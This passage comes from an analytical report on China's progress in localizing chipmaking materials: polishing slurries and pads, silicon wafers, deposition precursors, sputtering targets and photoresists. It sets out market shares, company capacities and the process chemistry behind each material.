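Chinese companies supply at least 39% by value of the polishing materials that chip factories in China buy, and Anji is the largest supplier overall. Chinese companies have a little over 40% of the pad market, and Dinglong holds nearly all of that share. Both firms sell to advanced fabs. They seem weakest in slurries for metals and films that matter mainly in the newest chips.

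### How a slurry and a pad remove material

In a polishing machine, a rotating head presses the wafer face down onto a larger rotating pad while slurry drips onto the pad. Chemicals in the slurry soften the top of the film or loosen its bonds. The pad pushes abrasive particles against the wafer, and they scrape the weakened layer away. High spots get more pressure and wear down faster, so the surface becomes flat. Chemicals alone would eat into high and low spots alike, and particles alone would work slowly and leave scratches.

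Most pads are polyurethane with tiny hollow spheres mixed in. The maker casts a block, cures it and slices it, which cuts some of the spheres open and leaves pores that hold slurry. Grooves in the surface spread fresh slurry and carry away debris. Polishing smooths the pad, so the machine roughens it again with a diamond-coated disc, which eventually wears the pad out. Hard pads flatten the wafer better because they bridge its low spots, but fabs use soft pads for finishing because they follow the surface and scratch less.

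The removal rate is the thickness of film that the process takes off per minute. A common approximation is

removal rate = K × pressure × speed

where K depends on the slurry, the pad and the film. A fab can polish faster by pressing harder, but it then risks more scratches and can damage fragile insulators.

Selectivity is the ratio of the removal rates of two films, as it is in wet etching. Suppose a slurry removes copper at 600 nm a minute, and the fab polishes for another 20 seconds after it reaches the layer beneath, to clear the last of the copper. At a selectivity of 100, the slurry also removes 2 nm of that layer. At a selectivity of 10, it removes 20 nm, which could be the layer's full thickness.

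Defects include scratches, leftover particles, corrosion pits and dishing, in which the middle of a wide copper line sinks below the insulator around it.

### Why each film needs its own slurry

Copper is soft and corrodes easily. A typical copper slurry contains hydrogen peroxide to oxidize the metal, a compound such as glycine to dissolve it, and an inhibitor that covers it with a protective film. Silica particles scrape this film off the high spots, where the copper dissolves, while the low spots stay protected. The fab stops polishing with this slurry at the barrier, a thin layer (often tantalum) that keeps copper out of the insulator. It then switches to a barrier slurry, which must remove several materials at similar rates to leave a flat surface.

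Tungsten is much harder than copper. Its slurries are usually acidic and often combine peroxide with an iron catalyst, which turns the surface into an oxide that the particles can scrape off. The same mixture would corrode copper wiring.

Silicon oxide is already oxidized, so peroxide does little to it. Slurries for polishing it often use silica particles in an alkaline liquid that loosens the surface. Others use cerium oxide (ceria), whose particles bond to the silicon oxide and pull pieces of it away. When a fab polishes the insulating trenches between transistors, the slurry has to remove oxide and stop on silicon nitride, so the supplier adds a compound that shields the nitride.

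More advanced chips need more polishing. Anji Technology's *Summary of the 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives about 10 polishing steps for a logic chip at 180nm, more than 20 at 14nm and more than 30 at 7nm. Moving from flat to 3D flash memory nearly doubles the number of steps. Fabs worldwide use more than 300 slurry formulas.

### Market shares in 2025

The consultancy Frost & Sullivan estimated the 2025 market shares for Dinglong, which plans to list in Hong Kong. It identified the other companies only by letter, but the descriptions clearly fit Anji, Fujifilm, the Japanese pad maker Fujibo and Qnity, an American company that DuPont spun off in 2025. The description of another American firm seems to combine details of two companies. Shares are by revenue, and "all polishing materials" means slurries, pads and the liquids that clean wafers after polishing.

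| Supplier | All polishing materials | Pads |
|---|---|---|
| Anji (China) | 22.5% | outside top five |
| Qnity (US) | 18.2% | 50.2% |
| Dinglong (China) | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| Unidentified American firm | 9.1% | 1.8% |
| Fujifilm (Japan) | 4.9% | outside top five |
| Fujibo (Japan) | outside top five | 2.5% |
| Unidentified Chinese firm | outside top five | 2.1% |

In pads, the two Chinese firms have 40.6% and the three foreign ones have 54.5%, so the localization rate by value is between about 41% and 46%. For all polishing materials, it could be between 39% and 68%, because the estimate doesn't identify the suppliers of the remaining 28.5%.

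Dinglong paid for the Frost & Sullivan estimate and has an interest in showing a high share. The company reported 1.39 billion yuan of polishing revenue in 2025, about 17% of a market that Frost & Sullivan put at 8.2 billion yuan ($1.1 billion). Dinglong's revenue is easy to check, but the size of the market is harder to verify.

Slurry is probably more localized than pads. Frost & Sullivan put the Chinese slurry market at 3.5 billion yuan. Anji sold about 1.85 billion yuan of polishing materials of all kinds, so it may have supplied as much as half of the slurry. Its share of the slurry market is lower if those sales include many cleaning liquids.

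Dinglong couldn't quickly replace Qnity if the United States cut off China's supply of Qnity pads. In 2025 Dinglong made 650,000 pads, counting the cushion layers that go under them, and had capacity for 825,000. Running at full capacity would have raised output by 27%. At Dinglong's average prices, the extra pads would be worth about 290 million yuan, only a fifth of Qnity's 1.4 billion yuan of pad sales in China. Fabs would also have to qualify Dinglong's pads for every step where they now use only Qnity's.

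### How Anji and Dinglong won their customers

Anji began with help from state projects and large orders from SMIC, then added customers and products. Its total revenue grew from 1.08 billion yuan in 2022 to 1.84 billion in 2024. Anji estimates that its share of the world slurry market rose from about 7% to 11% over the same period, using market totals from TECHCET. In 2025 its slurry revenue grew by 32%, to 2.04 billion yuan. In the first quarter of 2026, total revenue was 32.8% higher than a year earlier, according to Anji's *2026 年第一季度报告* (2026) ("First-quarter report 2026").

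Dinglong moved into polishing materials from printer toner. Toner grains have to be very uniform, and the company says this work helped it make abrasives for slurry. It also learned to make the hollow spheres, liquid polymer and cushion layer for its pads. This reduces its dependence on foreign ingredients, though reliance on imported abrasives and pad polymers remains a weakness for the Chinese industry.

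Memory makers provided much of Dinglong's growth. Its largest customer is a memory-chip company in Wuhan, which must be YMTC. That customer began buying in 2019 and spent 467 million yuan in 2025, about a third of Dinglong's polishing revenue. A DRAM maker in Hefei, clearly CXMT, has bought from Dinglong since 2020. Sales to a fab may also indicate how busy it is.

Dinglong's share of the market doubled in two years, if nearly all of its polishing sales were in China:

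| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's market for polishing materials (billion yuan) | 5.8 | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| Dinglong's polishing revenue (billion yuan) | 0.49 | 0.93 | 1.39 |
| Implied share | 9% | 13% | 17% |

Most of Dinglong's 2025 polishing revenue, about 1.08 billion yuan, came from pads. Subtracting that leaves roughly 300 million yuan for slurries and cleaning liquids, or about 6% of the Chinese market for those products. The plants that make them, which also make abrasives, ran at 19% of capacity. Dinglong describes the spare capacity as preparation for future demand, but it also shows how far its slurry business is behind Anji's.

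### Products on sale and products in tests

Both companies describe their range as running from mature to advanced nodes, which leaves out how much they sell at each. Their statements about particular products are more useful:

| Supplier | Product | Use | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anji | copper and barrier slurries | includes advanced nodes | volume sales, still growing |
| Anji | oxide slurries with Chinese abrasives | node not given | sales increasing |
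| Anji | silicon nitride slurries | node not given | a custom version on sale, several others in customer tests |
| Dinglong | hard and soft pads | logic and memory, mature and advanced | volume sales |
| Dinglong | alumina slurry for metal gates | advanced logic | volume sales for three years |
| Dinglong | copper barrier slurry | mature nodes | volume sales, third customer in 2026 |
| Dinglong | pads for polishing large bare wafers | wafer makers | in development |

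Dinglong's alumina slurry is the clearest example of a Chinese product used in a demanding polishing step. Many chips at 28nm and below have transistors with metal gates, which switch the current on and off, and the fab has to polish the metal down to a precise height. In May 2026, Dinglong announced that a prominent Chinese logic foundry had given it an award for supplying this slurry and the barrier slurry (Tang, *Dinglong Gains After Chinese Firm's Unit Gets Excellent Supplier Award*). Dinglong said the alumina slurry had fully met the foundry's needs in mass production. This may mean that the foundry no longer buys a foreign equivalent, or only that the product works well enough. The announcement also didn't specify what it meant by "advanced", which could be 28nm or 7nm.

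Sales to foreign chipmakers would be better evidence of quality, as they are for acids and gases. Anji reports that many overseas customers have recognized its products. Dinglong has agreements with several foreign customers but is still going through their tests. It is building a plant in Malaysia to serve buyers abroad.

### Why polishing materials moved faster than photoresists

Liao attributes the progress of China's slurry and pad makers to joint development with local fabs and the chance to gain experience with mature chips, memory and packaging before attempting advanced logic. This explains part of their progress, but resist makers, too, adapt their products to each fab and can start with easier layers.

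Testing is a bigger difference. A slurry maker can buy a polishing machine and measure removal rate, selectivity and scratches in its own laboratory. A resist maker needs a lithography machine, which costs far more and, for the finest resists, is under export control. The resist also has to work with the mask, the developer, the coating beneath it and the etching step. Mistakes in polishing are harder to fix, though, because a fab can't put back metal it has polished away, whereas it can strip off a bad coat of resist and start again if it notices the problem before etching.

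Much of the lead comes from starting earlier. Dinglong began work on pads ten years before photoresists, and in 2025 its resists, packaging materials and printer chips together brought in just 205 million yuan. If starting early matters this much, resist sales could grow quickly over the next few years, although this evidence comes from only one company.

The US listings also gave fabs more reason to replace polishing materials, which came largely from American companies, than to replace Japanese resist.

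### Slurries that remain foreign at the leading edge

Gaps in what Chinese suppliers report selling are the best clues to which slurries China still imports. Copper is not one of these gaps, since Anji's sales at advanced nodes are growing. Fujifilm estimates that copper and barrier slurries make up about 45% of the world slurry market, the largest share of any segment.

Cobalt slurry is a more likely gap. Below about 10nm, some chipmakers use cobalt in place of copper or tungsten in parts of the wiring. Cobalt corrodes easily, especially when it touches copper in a wet slurry, so the supplier has to protect both metals. Neither Anji nor Dinglong lists a cobalt slurry among its main products, though Anji develops custom slurries for new materials. Slurries for ruthenium, another candidate for the finest wiring, probably come from abroad. Few Chinese fabs make chips this advanced, so Chinese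 suppliers have few local customers to develop either slurry with.

Ceria slurries matter more to the chips China already makes. Every advanced logic chip needs insulating trenches, and fabs usually polish them with ceria. Anji sells ceria slurries, but it first used its own ceria in an oxide-polishing slurry in 2025. Several of its nitride slurries were still in testing that year. Advanced Chinese fabs therefore probably still buy some of these slurries from foreign companies such as Japan's Resonac.

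## How far has China come in silicon wafers, deposition precursors and sputtering targets?

Slurries, acids and most etching gases are removed from the wafer after use, but the silicon and the films deposited on it remain, so contaminants in the silicon or films can stay in the chip for as long as it runs. Chinese companies supply about half of the 300 mm wafers that fabs in China use, but probably a smaller share of those with the most demanding specifications. They also sell sputtering targets to leading fabs abroad. Their position in precursors varies widely by film.

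### From molten silicon to a finished wafer

A wafer maker melts very pure silicon in a quartz crucible at just over 1,400°C and lowers a small seed crystal until it touches the surface. A machine then slowly turns and raises the seed, and silicon freezes onto it in the same crystal pattern, forming a single crystal, or ingot, slightly wider than the finished wafers. If the crystal grows too fast for the cooling rate, the gaps left by missing atoms gather into tiny voids, and if it grows too slowly, surplus atoms form clusters. Makers of large crystals often put a magnet around the crucible to slow currents in the melt, which limits the oxygen the crystal picks up from the quartz.

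The maker grinds the ingot into an even cylinder and slices it into wafers with fine wires. Sawing leaves cracks and ripples, so machines grind both faces, a chemical bath removes the damaged layer, and several rounds of polishing make the wafer flat and smooth.

Some wafers go through epitaxy. The maker heats a polished wafer to about 1,100°C in a silicon-containing gas, and a new layer a few micrometres thick grows on it, continuing its crystal structure. This layer is free of the voids that form during crystal pulling, and it can have different doping from the wafer beneath. According to NSIG's July 2026 reply to the Shanghai exchange, its 300 mm polished wafers go mainly into memory chips and its epitaxial wafers into logic and power chips.

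Tolerances tighten with each node. NSIG's *2024年年度报告摘要* (2025) ("Summary of the 2024 annual report") says that some limits on defects, impurities and flatness differ between nodes by up to several orders of magnitude. A 30 nm bump on a 300 mm wafer is proportional to a 3 cm bump on a plain 300 km wide, but it can use up much of the narrow height range in which a lithography machine prints a sharp image.

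### Test wafers and prime wafers

Fabs make chips only on prime wafers. They use test wafers to check that a machine is clean or that a film has the right thickness, and to fill empty slots in a furnace. Test wafers are cheaper and have looser specifications, and a fab can often strip and reuse them. They are also an easy first sale for a new supplier, because a defective one doesn't ruin any chips.

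A localization rate that counts all wafers can therefore overstate how much Chinese suppliers contribute to chips. NSIG's published figures for polished and epitaxial wafers don't separate prime wafers from the rest. The company aims to raise prime wafers to 80–85% of its 300 mm sales volume within one or two years, so their share is presumably below 80% now. Its newer plant in Taiyuan had begun selling prime wafers in volume by April 2026, according to Li Shuying of Guosen Securities. In the first half of the year, the plant won 22 new customers and started volume production of 42 new products.

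### Capacity and sales

Chinese companies' share of global semiconductor wafer capacity rose from 3% in 2020 to about 28% in 2025, according to Bernstein Research estimates in Nikkei Asia's *China targets 70% advanced domestic silicon wafer use by 2026*. The largest Chinese producer of 300 mm wafers is Eswin, which is based in Xi'an and listed its shares in October 2025. TrendForce's *China's 12-Inch Silicon Wafers Hit the Accelerator* (2026) reports that Eswin's production and sales have each passed 1 million wafers a month. NSIG could make 1 million a month at the end of June 2026 and expects to reach 1.2 million by the end of the year, according to its half-year report.

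| Company | 300 mm wafers | Finished stock written down, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Eswin | over 1 million a month sold, 1.8 million a month planned | 23% |
| NSIG | capacity of 1 million a month | 30% |
| Lion | about 187,000 a month sold in the first half of 2026 | 25% |
| Zhongxin Wafer | building capacity for another 300,000 polished wafers a month | 40% |
| TCL Zhonghuan | planning a plant for 700,000 a month | 30% |

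The write-down figures come from NSIG's comparison with its rivals and cover each company's entire inventory of finished goods, so TCL Zhonghuan's figure includes its large solar business. All five companies expected to sell a substantial part of their inventory for less than it cost them.

NSIG and Eswin could in theory meet most of China's demand. Eswin said that 1.2 million wafers a month would cover 40% of it, which implies a market of about 3 million. Together the two companies should have capacity for 2.4 million by the end of 2026, or 80% of that market. But both export, new plants take time to fill, and the wafers may not be the kinds that fabs need.

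### Why wafer makers lose money while sales grow

NSIG sold over 90% more 300 mm wafers in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but its revenue from them rose only 57%, so revenue per wafer fell by at least 17%. According to NSIG, prices for four of its main 300 mm products after the end of 2025 were only 5–10% below their 2025 average. The rest of the fall could reflect higher prices in early 2025 or a shift toward cheaper products.

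Equipment costs make low prices hard to bear. According to Yicai's *Chinese 12-inch Wafer King Eswin Rises on USD1.8 Billion Factory Plan*, Eswin will spend 12.5 billion yuan on a plant in Wuhan for 500,000 wafers a month. Suppose it writes off the whole cost evenly over ten years. At full output, each wafer would have to cover

12.5 billion yuan / (10 × 12 × 500,000) ≈ 208 yuan

and at half output about 417 yuan. Lion's 300 mm wafers sold for an average of about 545 yuan in the first half of 2026, judging by the revenue and volume that TrendForce reports. A half-empty plant would therefore have little left to pay for silicon, power and staff. At NSIG, depreciation of fixed assets came to about a third of revenue in 2025.

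NSIG's net loss grew to 965 million yuan in the first half of 2026, from 367 million a year earlier. NSIG attributes about 420 million yuan of additional costs to exchange rates, research and write-downs, and its gross margin improved from −13.1% to −8.3%, so wafers were not the main reason for the larger loss. Eswin had not made a profit as of May 2026. Lion returned to profit in the first half of 2026, although it also makes products other than wafers.

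Lion's sales suggest that price depends heavily on the type of wafer. Its epitaxial wafers sold for about 795 yuan each and its polished wafers for about 333 yuan. Epitaxy adds a production step, but the polished wafers probably also include more test wafers.

The market has begun to recover. TrendForce reports that Shin-Etsu, Sumco and GlobalWafers raised prices in May 2026 by 5–8% for standard 300 mm wafers and by 18–22% for high-end ones used in AI and high-performance computing. Ningbo QL Electronics, a Chinese supplier, followed with increases of 10–15% from July. Companies with customers for high-end wafers are best placed to benefit, and most of these companies are still foreign.

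### How many advanced wafers are Chinese?

Bernstein estimated that China met about 50% of its demand for 300 mm wafers in 2025. Goldman Sachs forecast 45%, up from 25% in 2022, according to *China's Underestimated Semiconductor Silicon Wafer Industry* (2026), by the Washington think tank Silverado. The Goldman figure is production in China as a share of all demand there, including demand from foreign-owned fabs. Chinese-owned fabs use a higher share of local wafers.

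Customs data offer a rough check. China imported 839 tonnes of wafers in the first four months of 2026. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, so this is at most 1.6 million 300 mm wafers a month, or 55% of a market of 3 million. The true number is lower because the tonnage includes smaller wafers and some products that are not for chips. Unless fabs were running down their stocks, plants in China were therefore supplying at least 45% of China's 300 mm wafers.

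There seems to be no published figure for China's share of prime wafers for advanced logic and memory, but it is probably below 50%. A chip executive told Nikkei Asia that local wafers are basically good enough for mature chips but that some advanced production still requires foreign suppliers. If Chinese wafers have more than half of the mature market and about half of the total, they must have less than half of the advanced market.

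Trade values also suggest that China is weaker in high-end wafers. China is a net exporter of wafers by weight, but Silverado notes that it is still a net importer by value. One company operating in China said local suppliers charge half to two-thirds of the usual world price. Some of this price difference comes from competition, so it doesn't reflect quality alone.

NSIG says it is the only Chinese supplier of high-end wafers for advanced processes at many of the country's main fabs, and that for some of these products no Chinese competitor has completed customer qualification. If so, those fabs have no second Chinese source and would have to turn to Japan, Taiwan, South Korea or Germany if NSIG had a bad batch.

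NSIG gives a more specific list of what China lacks: very heavily doped epitaxial wafers, wafers with low oxygen and high electrical resistance, wafers annealed in argon, substrates for high-resolution image sensors, and silicon-on-insulator wafers, which have a buried insulating layer. Many of these are for power chips, radio chips and cameras, so the list is more informative about the breadth of the foreign companies' catalogues than about AI processors. NSIG already sells epitaxial wafers for logic and low-defect wafers for memory in volume, but acknowledges that it trails the world's five largest makers in cost and number of qualified products.

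Memory is probably more localized than logic. Eswin supplies CXMT and YMTC, and its foreign customers include Micron. Samsung and SK Hynix are testing its wafers. Eswin and NSIG also sell to TSMC, which is good evidence of quality, though neither says which TSMC processes use its wafers. NSIG has also won orders for high-end 300 mm prime wafers from a major European chipmaker.

Beijing reportedly wants more than 70% of the wafers fabs use to be Chinese by the end of 2026. Nikkei Asia's sources describe this as an unspoken mandate for fabs. SMIC has asked chip designers to accept local wafers, and the display maker BOE has asked the same of its driver chip suppliers. A fab can reach 70% by switching its test wafers and mature products first, so meeting the target would not show that advanced fabs could do without imports.

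### What precursors do

A precursor carries atoms to the wafer in a vapour. In chemical vapour deposition, the vapour flows continuously over a hot wafer and reacts there to form a solid film, while the by-products flow away. The film grows as long as the vapour flows, so its thickness depends on time, temperature and flow rate.

Atomic layer deposition gives finer control by keeping the two ingredients apart. To make aluminium oxide, for example, the tool first releases trimethylaluminium, which sticks to the surface until no free places remain. The tool flushes out the excess, then releases water vapour, which reacts with the attached molecules to form oxide and prepares the surface for the next layer. It then flushes the chamber again. Each cycle adds about 0.1 nm, so a 5 nm film takes about 50 cycles. Because each reaction stops by itself, the film can cover the walls of a deep, narrow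 hole almost as evenly as a flat surface.

Many precursors are liquids or solids at room temperature, and the tool has to heat them to get enough vapour. Small errors matter because vapour pressure rises steeply with temperature. The fractional change per degree is roughly

ΔH / (R × T²)

where ΔH is the heat of vaporization, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. For a precursor with a ΔH of 60 kJ per mole at 350 K (77°C), this is 60,000 / (8.314 × 350²), or about 6% per degree. If the container is too cool, too little vapour reaches the wafer and the film has gaps. If it is too hot, the compound can break down in the pipes and shed particles. A solid precursor brings another difficulty, because its grains change shape as they evaporate, which can change the dose.

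A supplier therefore has to match a competitor's purity and also suit the tool's container, valves, heating and pulse times. Liao argues that this is why precursor makers have to test their products jointly with toolmakers and fabs. The shift to Chinese deposition tools should help local suppliers, since a fab has to qualify the chemical again on a new tool anyway.

### Chinese precursors by film

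China's position in deposition precursors varies widely from one chemical to another. It is a leading exporter of tungsten hexafluoride but still depends on Japan for the purest grade of dichlorosilane.

| Film | Typical precursor | Chinese supply |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon oxide | TEOS, a liquid silicon compound | volume sales, including by Hengkun |
| Tungsten | tungsten hexafluoride | strong, with exports by PERIC |
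| Silicon nitride | dichlorosilane and related compounds | weak in ultrapure dichlorosilane |
| Aluminium oxide | trimethylaluminium | made by Nata, which started with LED makers |
| Hafnium and zirconium oxides | metal-organic compounds | Yoke, largely through a Korean subsidiary |
| Cobalt, ruthenium, molybdenum | metal-organic compounds and chlorides | little evidence of volume supply |

Hafnium and zirconium oxides matter most for advanced chips. Logic chips at 28nm and below generally use hafnium oxide to insulate the transistor's gate, and DRAM makers use zirconium oxide in the capacitors that store data. Yoke Technology, based in Jiangsu province, entered the precursor business by buying UP Chemical, a South Korean supplier to SK Hynix. The purchase gave Yoke technology that a leading memory maker has approved, but Chinese fabs still have to import precursors made at the Korean plant.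 Some estimates may count these imports as domestic because a Chinese company owns the plant.

Chinese fabs probably still import many precursors for the newest metals and the thinnest insulating films. The main foreign suppliers include Merck, Air Liquide, Entegris and Japan's Adeka. Levi Li expects the import deposits on dichlorosilane to favour Chinese suppliers (*China's up to 99.2% anti-dumping duty on Japan DCS*, 2026). Deposits would help them less with a hafnium compound that no Chinese company has qualified on a fab's tools.

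### What makes a good sputtering target

A target starts as very pure metal. Copper for chip wiring is commonly 99.9999% pure, but the limits on some elements are much tighter. Sodium drifts through insulators and changes how transistors switch, and traces of uranium and thorium emit particles that can flip bits in memory.

The metal consists of many small crystals called grains, and atoms leave some crystal faces more readily than others. A target with large or uneven grains therefore deposits a thicker film on some parts of the wafer than on others. The maker forges, rolls and heats the plate, often several times, until its grains are small and point in a consistent mix of directions.

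The maker then joins the plate to a water-cooled backing plate. Solder is enough for some targets, but it can melt at high power. For high-power targets, the maker often presses the two metals together at high temperature until atoms diffuse across the joint. A gap in the joint leaves a hot spot, which can warp or crack the target and scatter particles over the wafers. Ultrasound can reveal such gaps before the target leaves the factory.

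A sputtering target is easier to qualify than a resist or a precursor in one respect, because the fab can deposit a film on a test wafer and measure its thickness, electrical resistance and particle count the same day. The fab still has to check how the target behaves as it wears down and whether the finished chips last.

### Jiangfeng and its rivals

Jiangfeng Electronics, near Ningbo, is China's leading maker of targets for chips. It makes them from the main wiring metals, including aluminium, titanium, tantalum and copper. It reported about 2.3 billion yuan of target sales in 2024, up roughly 40% from 2023, though this includes targets for displays. Liao also names Grinm Advanced Materials and Ashine as suppliers that are replacing imports.

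Jiangfeng's foreign customers are the best evidence of its quality. It was already selling to TSMC, SK Hynix and other foreign chipmakers when it went public in 2017, long before most Chinese fabs had a strong political reason to buy locally. In 2025 it proposed raising money partly for a sputtering target plant in South Korea, which a company that depended on captive Chinese customers would have little reason to build. As with wafers, the customer list doesn't show which products each fab buys. A fab may buy aluminium targets for older products from Jiangfeng and tantalum targets for its newest chips from another supplier.

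Japan still leads the world market for chip sputtering targets, and JX Advanced Metals puts its own share at about 60%. Chinese fabs could probably replace JX's targets in many uses, but Jiangfeng would need time to expand production and qualify its targets on each process.

### Which of the three is furthest ahead?

Targets are probably furthest ahead, followed by wafers and then precursors. Liao similarly puts selected targets among China's faster-moving materials and advanced precursors among the remaining bottlenecks. Targets' lead over wafers is less certain than the lead of either over precursors, because it rests largely on one company and the wafer makers Eswin and NSIG also sell to leading foreign fabs. The main reason to place wafers lower is that NSIG itself describes shortages of high-end products, while the evidence on targets shows no comparable gap.

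Wafers accounted for 33.1% of the market for wafer-fabrication materials in 2023, according to a 2026 note by the Chinese consultancy Handing. A modest gain in localizing wafers can therefore raise China's overall localization rate by more than fully localizing sputtering targets would.

Precursors would probably cause the most trouble if foreign supplies were cut off. Fabs can stockpile wafers and targets, and they have Chinese alternatives for many uses. But some precursors degrade in storage, and a fab needs a suitable one for each film it deposits. An advanced logic fab, for example, could not complete its transistors without its hafnium precursor.

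## How far has China come in photoresists?

Chinese companies sell g-line, i-line and KrF resists to fabs in volume. Several also sell ArF resists for production, including immersion ArF resist, which prints the finest layers a fab can make without EUV, but their known orders are small. Chinese EUV resist is still at the research stage. Fabs in China rely on foreign suppliers for some of the coatings that go above and below the resist, and a local resist may be useless without those coatings.

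### How a chemically amplified resist works

Dinglong's half-year report for 2025 describes a photoresist as a mixture of a light-sensitive compound, a resin that forms the film, a solvent and additives. In g-line and most i-line resists, the light-sensitive compound keeps the resin from dissolving, and each photon changes at most about one molecule of it, so exposure takes a lot of light. The first 248 nm light sources were dim, so researchers at IBM developed the more sensitive chemically amplified resist in the early 1980s. KrF and ArF resists, and most EUV resists, are now chemically amplified.

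The resin in a chemically amplified resist has side groups that stop it from dissolving in alkaline developer. The fab spins the liquid resist onto the wafer and bakes off most of the solvent. In the lithography machine, light breaks up another ingredient, the photoacid generator, which releases acid. During a second bake, usually at around 100°C, the acid moves through the film and cuts side groups off the resin. The reactions don't consume the acid, so one acid molecule can remove a hundred or more groups. Finally, the developer dissolves the resin that has lost its side groups and leaves the rest as the pattern.

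Suppliers also add a little base, called a quencher, to neutralize acid that strays into the dark areas. This sharpens the edges of the pattern, but the resist then needs more light.

A photoresist's resin has to suit the wavelength of light used to expose it. KrF resists usually contain polyhydroxystyrene, whose ring-shaped groups withstand etching well. Those rings absorb too much of the 193 nm light used in ArF lithography, so ArF resists use acrylate polymers instead. A company that has mastered KrF resist must therefore learn to make a different polymer before it can sell ArF resist.

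### Resolution, sensitivity and roughness

Resist makers want fine resolution, high sensitivity (so that each exposure needs little light) and smooth line edges, which Huxiu calls a triangle of conflicting goals. A longer or hotter bake lets each acid molecule remove more side groups, so the scanner needs less light and can expose more wafers an hour. But the acid also travels farther, which blurs the pattern. A 10 nm blur hardly affects a 250 nm line but is more than a quarter of the width of a 38 nm line.

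Using less light also makes the edges rougher. Photons arrive at random, so a spot that receives N photons on average will typically receive about √N more or fewer. The relative variation is 1/√N, and halving the dose raises it by 41%. Engineers often compare resists with a single number that combines the three goals:

Z = half-pitch³ × roughness² × dose

A lower Z is better, and Z stays roughly constant for a given chemistry. If a resist works at a half-pitch of 45 nm, printing 38 nm with the same roughness requires raising the dose by a factor of (45/38)³, or about 1.7. The fab would then expose fewer wafers an hour on some of its most expensive machines, unless the supplier developed a better chemistry.

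### Why one good resist is not enough

The best compromise differs from layer to layer. A resist that masks the wafer during doping has to be thick enough to stop the ions, while one for fine lines has to be thin because tall, narrow lines topple when the developer dries. Makers of 3D flash memory use KrF resist several micrometres thick to cut the edge of the memory stack into a staircase, trimming the same coat back many times between etches.

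According to Huxiu, logic chips, DRAM and flash memory need different ArF resists, and the resist may also differ between layers of the same chip and between production lines. Two fabs that print the same pattern can have different scanners, bake plates and films under the resist. A Chinese company that gets one ArF resist approved has therefore replaced a foreign product in perhaps one or two of a chip's dozens of layers. Japanese suppliers have accumulated thousands of recipes proven in production.

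### g-line, i-line and KrF

Chinese suppliers are best established in g-line and i-line resists. Ruihong, a Suzhou subsidiary of the chemical maker Crystal Clear, has made photoresist for more than 30 years. It finished a state-funded i-line project in 2018 and now supplies the Chinese chipmakers SMIC, CXMT, Hua Hong and Nexchip in volume. Kempur in Beijing and Hengkun in Xiamen also sell i-line resist. Yet estimates put the Chinese share of the market for these older resists at only a little above 20% or 30%.

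Red Avenue is the leading Chinese company in KrF resists. It began by selling chemicals for tyres and later took control of Kempur. It sells high-resolution KrF resists and negative ones, in which the exposed areas stay on the wafer, and makes some of the resin itself. TrendForce's *China's Chip Materials Drive Intensifies* (2026), citing the Chinese outlet Finance WUJI, reports that Red Avenue has over 40% of the domestic KrF market. The same article puts China's share of KrF and ArF resist at under 1%.

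The 40% is probably Red Avenue's share of the KrF resist that Chinese companies sell. It can't be a share of all the KrF resist that fabs in China buy. Frost & Sullivan put that market at 2.4 billion yuan in 2025, so 40% would be about 960 million yuan, but Red Avenue earned nearly 200 million yuan from chip resists of all classes in the first half of that year.

Red Avenue has competition. Ruihong has several KrF resists in mass production, Hengkun sells some in volume, and Dinglong has batch orders for four. Xuzhou B&C, a private company in Jiangsu province part-owned by Huawei's investment arm, says that leading foundries have approved its mid- to high-end KrF and ArF resists and that sales are beginning to grow.

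Advanced fabs also use KrF resist on their coarser layers, but the suppliers rarely say which layers they serve. Dinglong plans to focus its KrF work on chips at 90nm to 28nm and on low-defect thick resists, which suggests it sees makers of memory and mature logic chips as its main customers.

### ArF, dry and immersion

Dry ArF machines have air between the lens and the wafer, and fabs use them mainly for nodes around 90nm and 65nm. Immersion machines put water in the gap and are used for nodes down to 7nm. The water makes the resist harder to design because it can wash acid generator out of the film and onto the lens, and a droplet left behind as the wafer moves can ruin the pattern beneath it. Suppliers either add a water-repellent polymer that rises to the surface of the resist or sell a separate top coat.

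At least five Chinese companies have sold ArF resist or say that they are starting to:

| Supplier | What it reports | Node or type |
|---|---|---|
| Nata | six products through customer tests by the end of 2025 | 28nm immersion, among others |
| Dinglong | batch orders for four products by June 2026 | includes immersion, node not given |
| Red Avenue | several products approved and on sale | dry and immersion |
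| Xuzhou B&C | approved by leading foundries, sales starting to grow | 90nm to 28nm |
| Hengkun | one approval reported, small sales | not given |

Nata has been selling ArF resist for longer than most Chinese suppliers. Its ArF revenue passed 10 million yuan in 2024, according to the China Daily article *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* (Ma, 2026). Huxiu reported in July 2026 that Nata was the only Chinese company supplying 28nm immersion resist commercially in batches. Dinglong had already announced deliveries of immersion resist to two large foundries by then, but it didn't name the node, so Huxiu may be right.

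Red Avenue's ArF business grew by more than 800% in 2025, according to the broker's note *电子材料业务延续高增长，启动H股上市推动国际化布局* (2026) ("Electronic materials keep growing fast; Hong Kong listing to drive international expansion"). Growth that fast usually means sales were tiny the year before. The note also says the products have passed customer tests and volumes are rising.

A product's status can change quickly. Hengkun's ArF resist was still in customer tests in December 2024, but by July 2025 it had passed them and was selling in small amounts, according to 市值风云 (2025), a Chinese investment site.

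Dinglong says its KrF and ArF resists cover every mainstream node that Chinese fabs use, which probably means that it has developed a product for each node, whether or not a fab has bought it. In its plans, the company says it is still seeking breakthroughs in immersion resist for 28nm to 7nm, and in its 2025 annual report summary it says that China does not yet produce KrF, ArF or EUV resist on a large scale.

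Xuzhou B&C is similarly cautious about advanced nodes. Its chairman, Fu Zhiwei, wants to mass-produce several core resist materials for these nodes within five years, by about 2031, according to TrendForce's *China Pushes Advanced Photoresist as Xuzhou B&C Targets KrF and ArF* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post. The company reportedly made a breakthrough in immersion resist for 14nm in 2024, but the five-year goal suggests that this product is not yet selling widely.

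The most important resists for AI chips are the immersion resists used for the finest layers of SMIC's 7nm-class processes. SMIC has to print these layers by multipatterning, so a line that is slightly too wide in one exposure leaves too little room for the lines from the next. In the statements described here, none of the five suppliers says its resist is used for these layers. They more likely supply resists for coarser layers or older chips, and the finest layers probably still use Japanese resist.

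### Why capacity in tonnes says little about use

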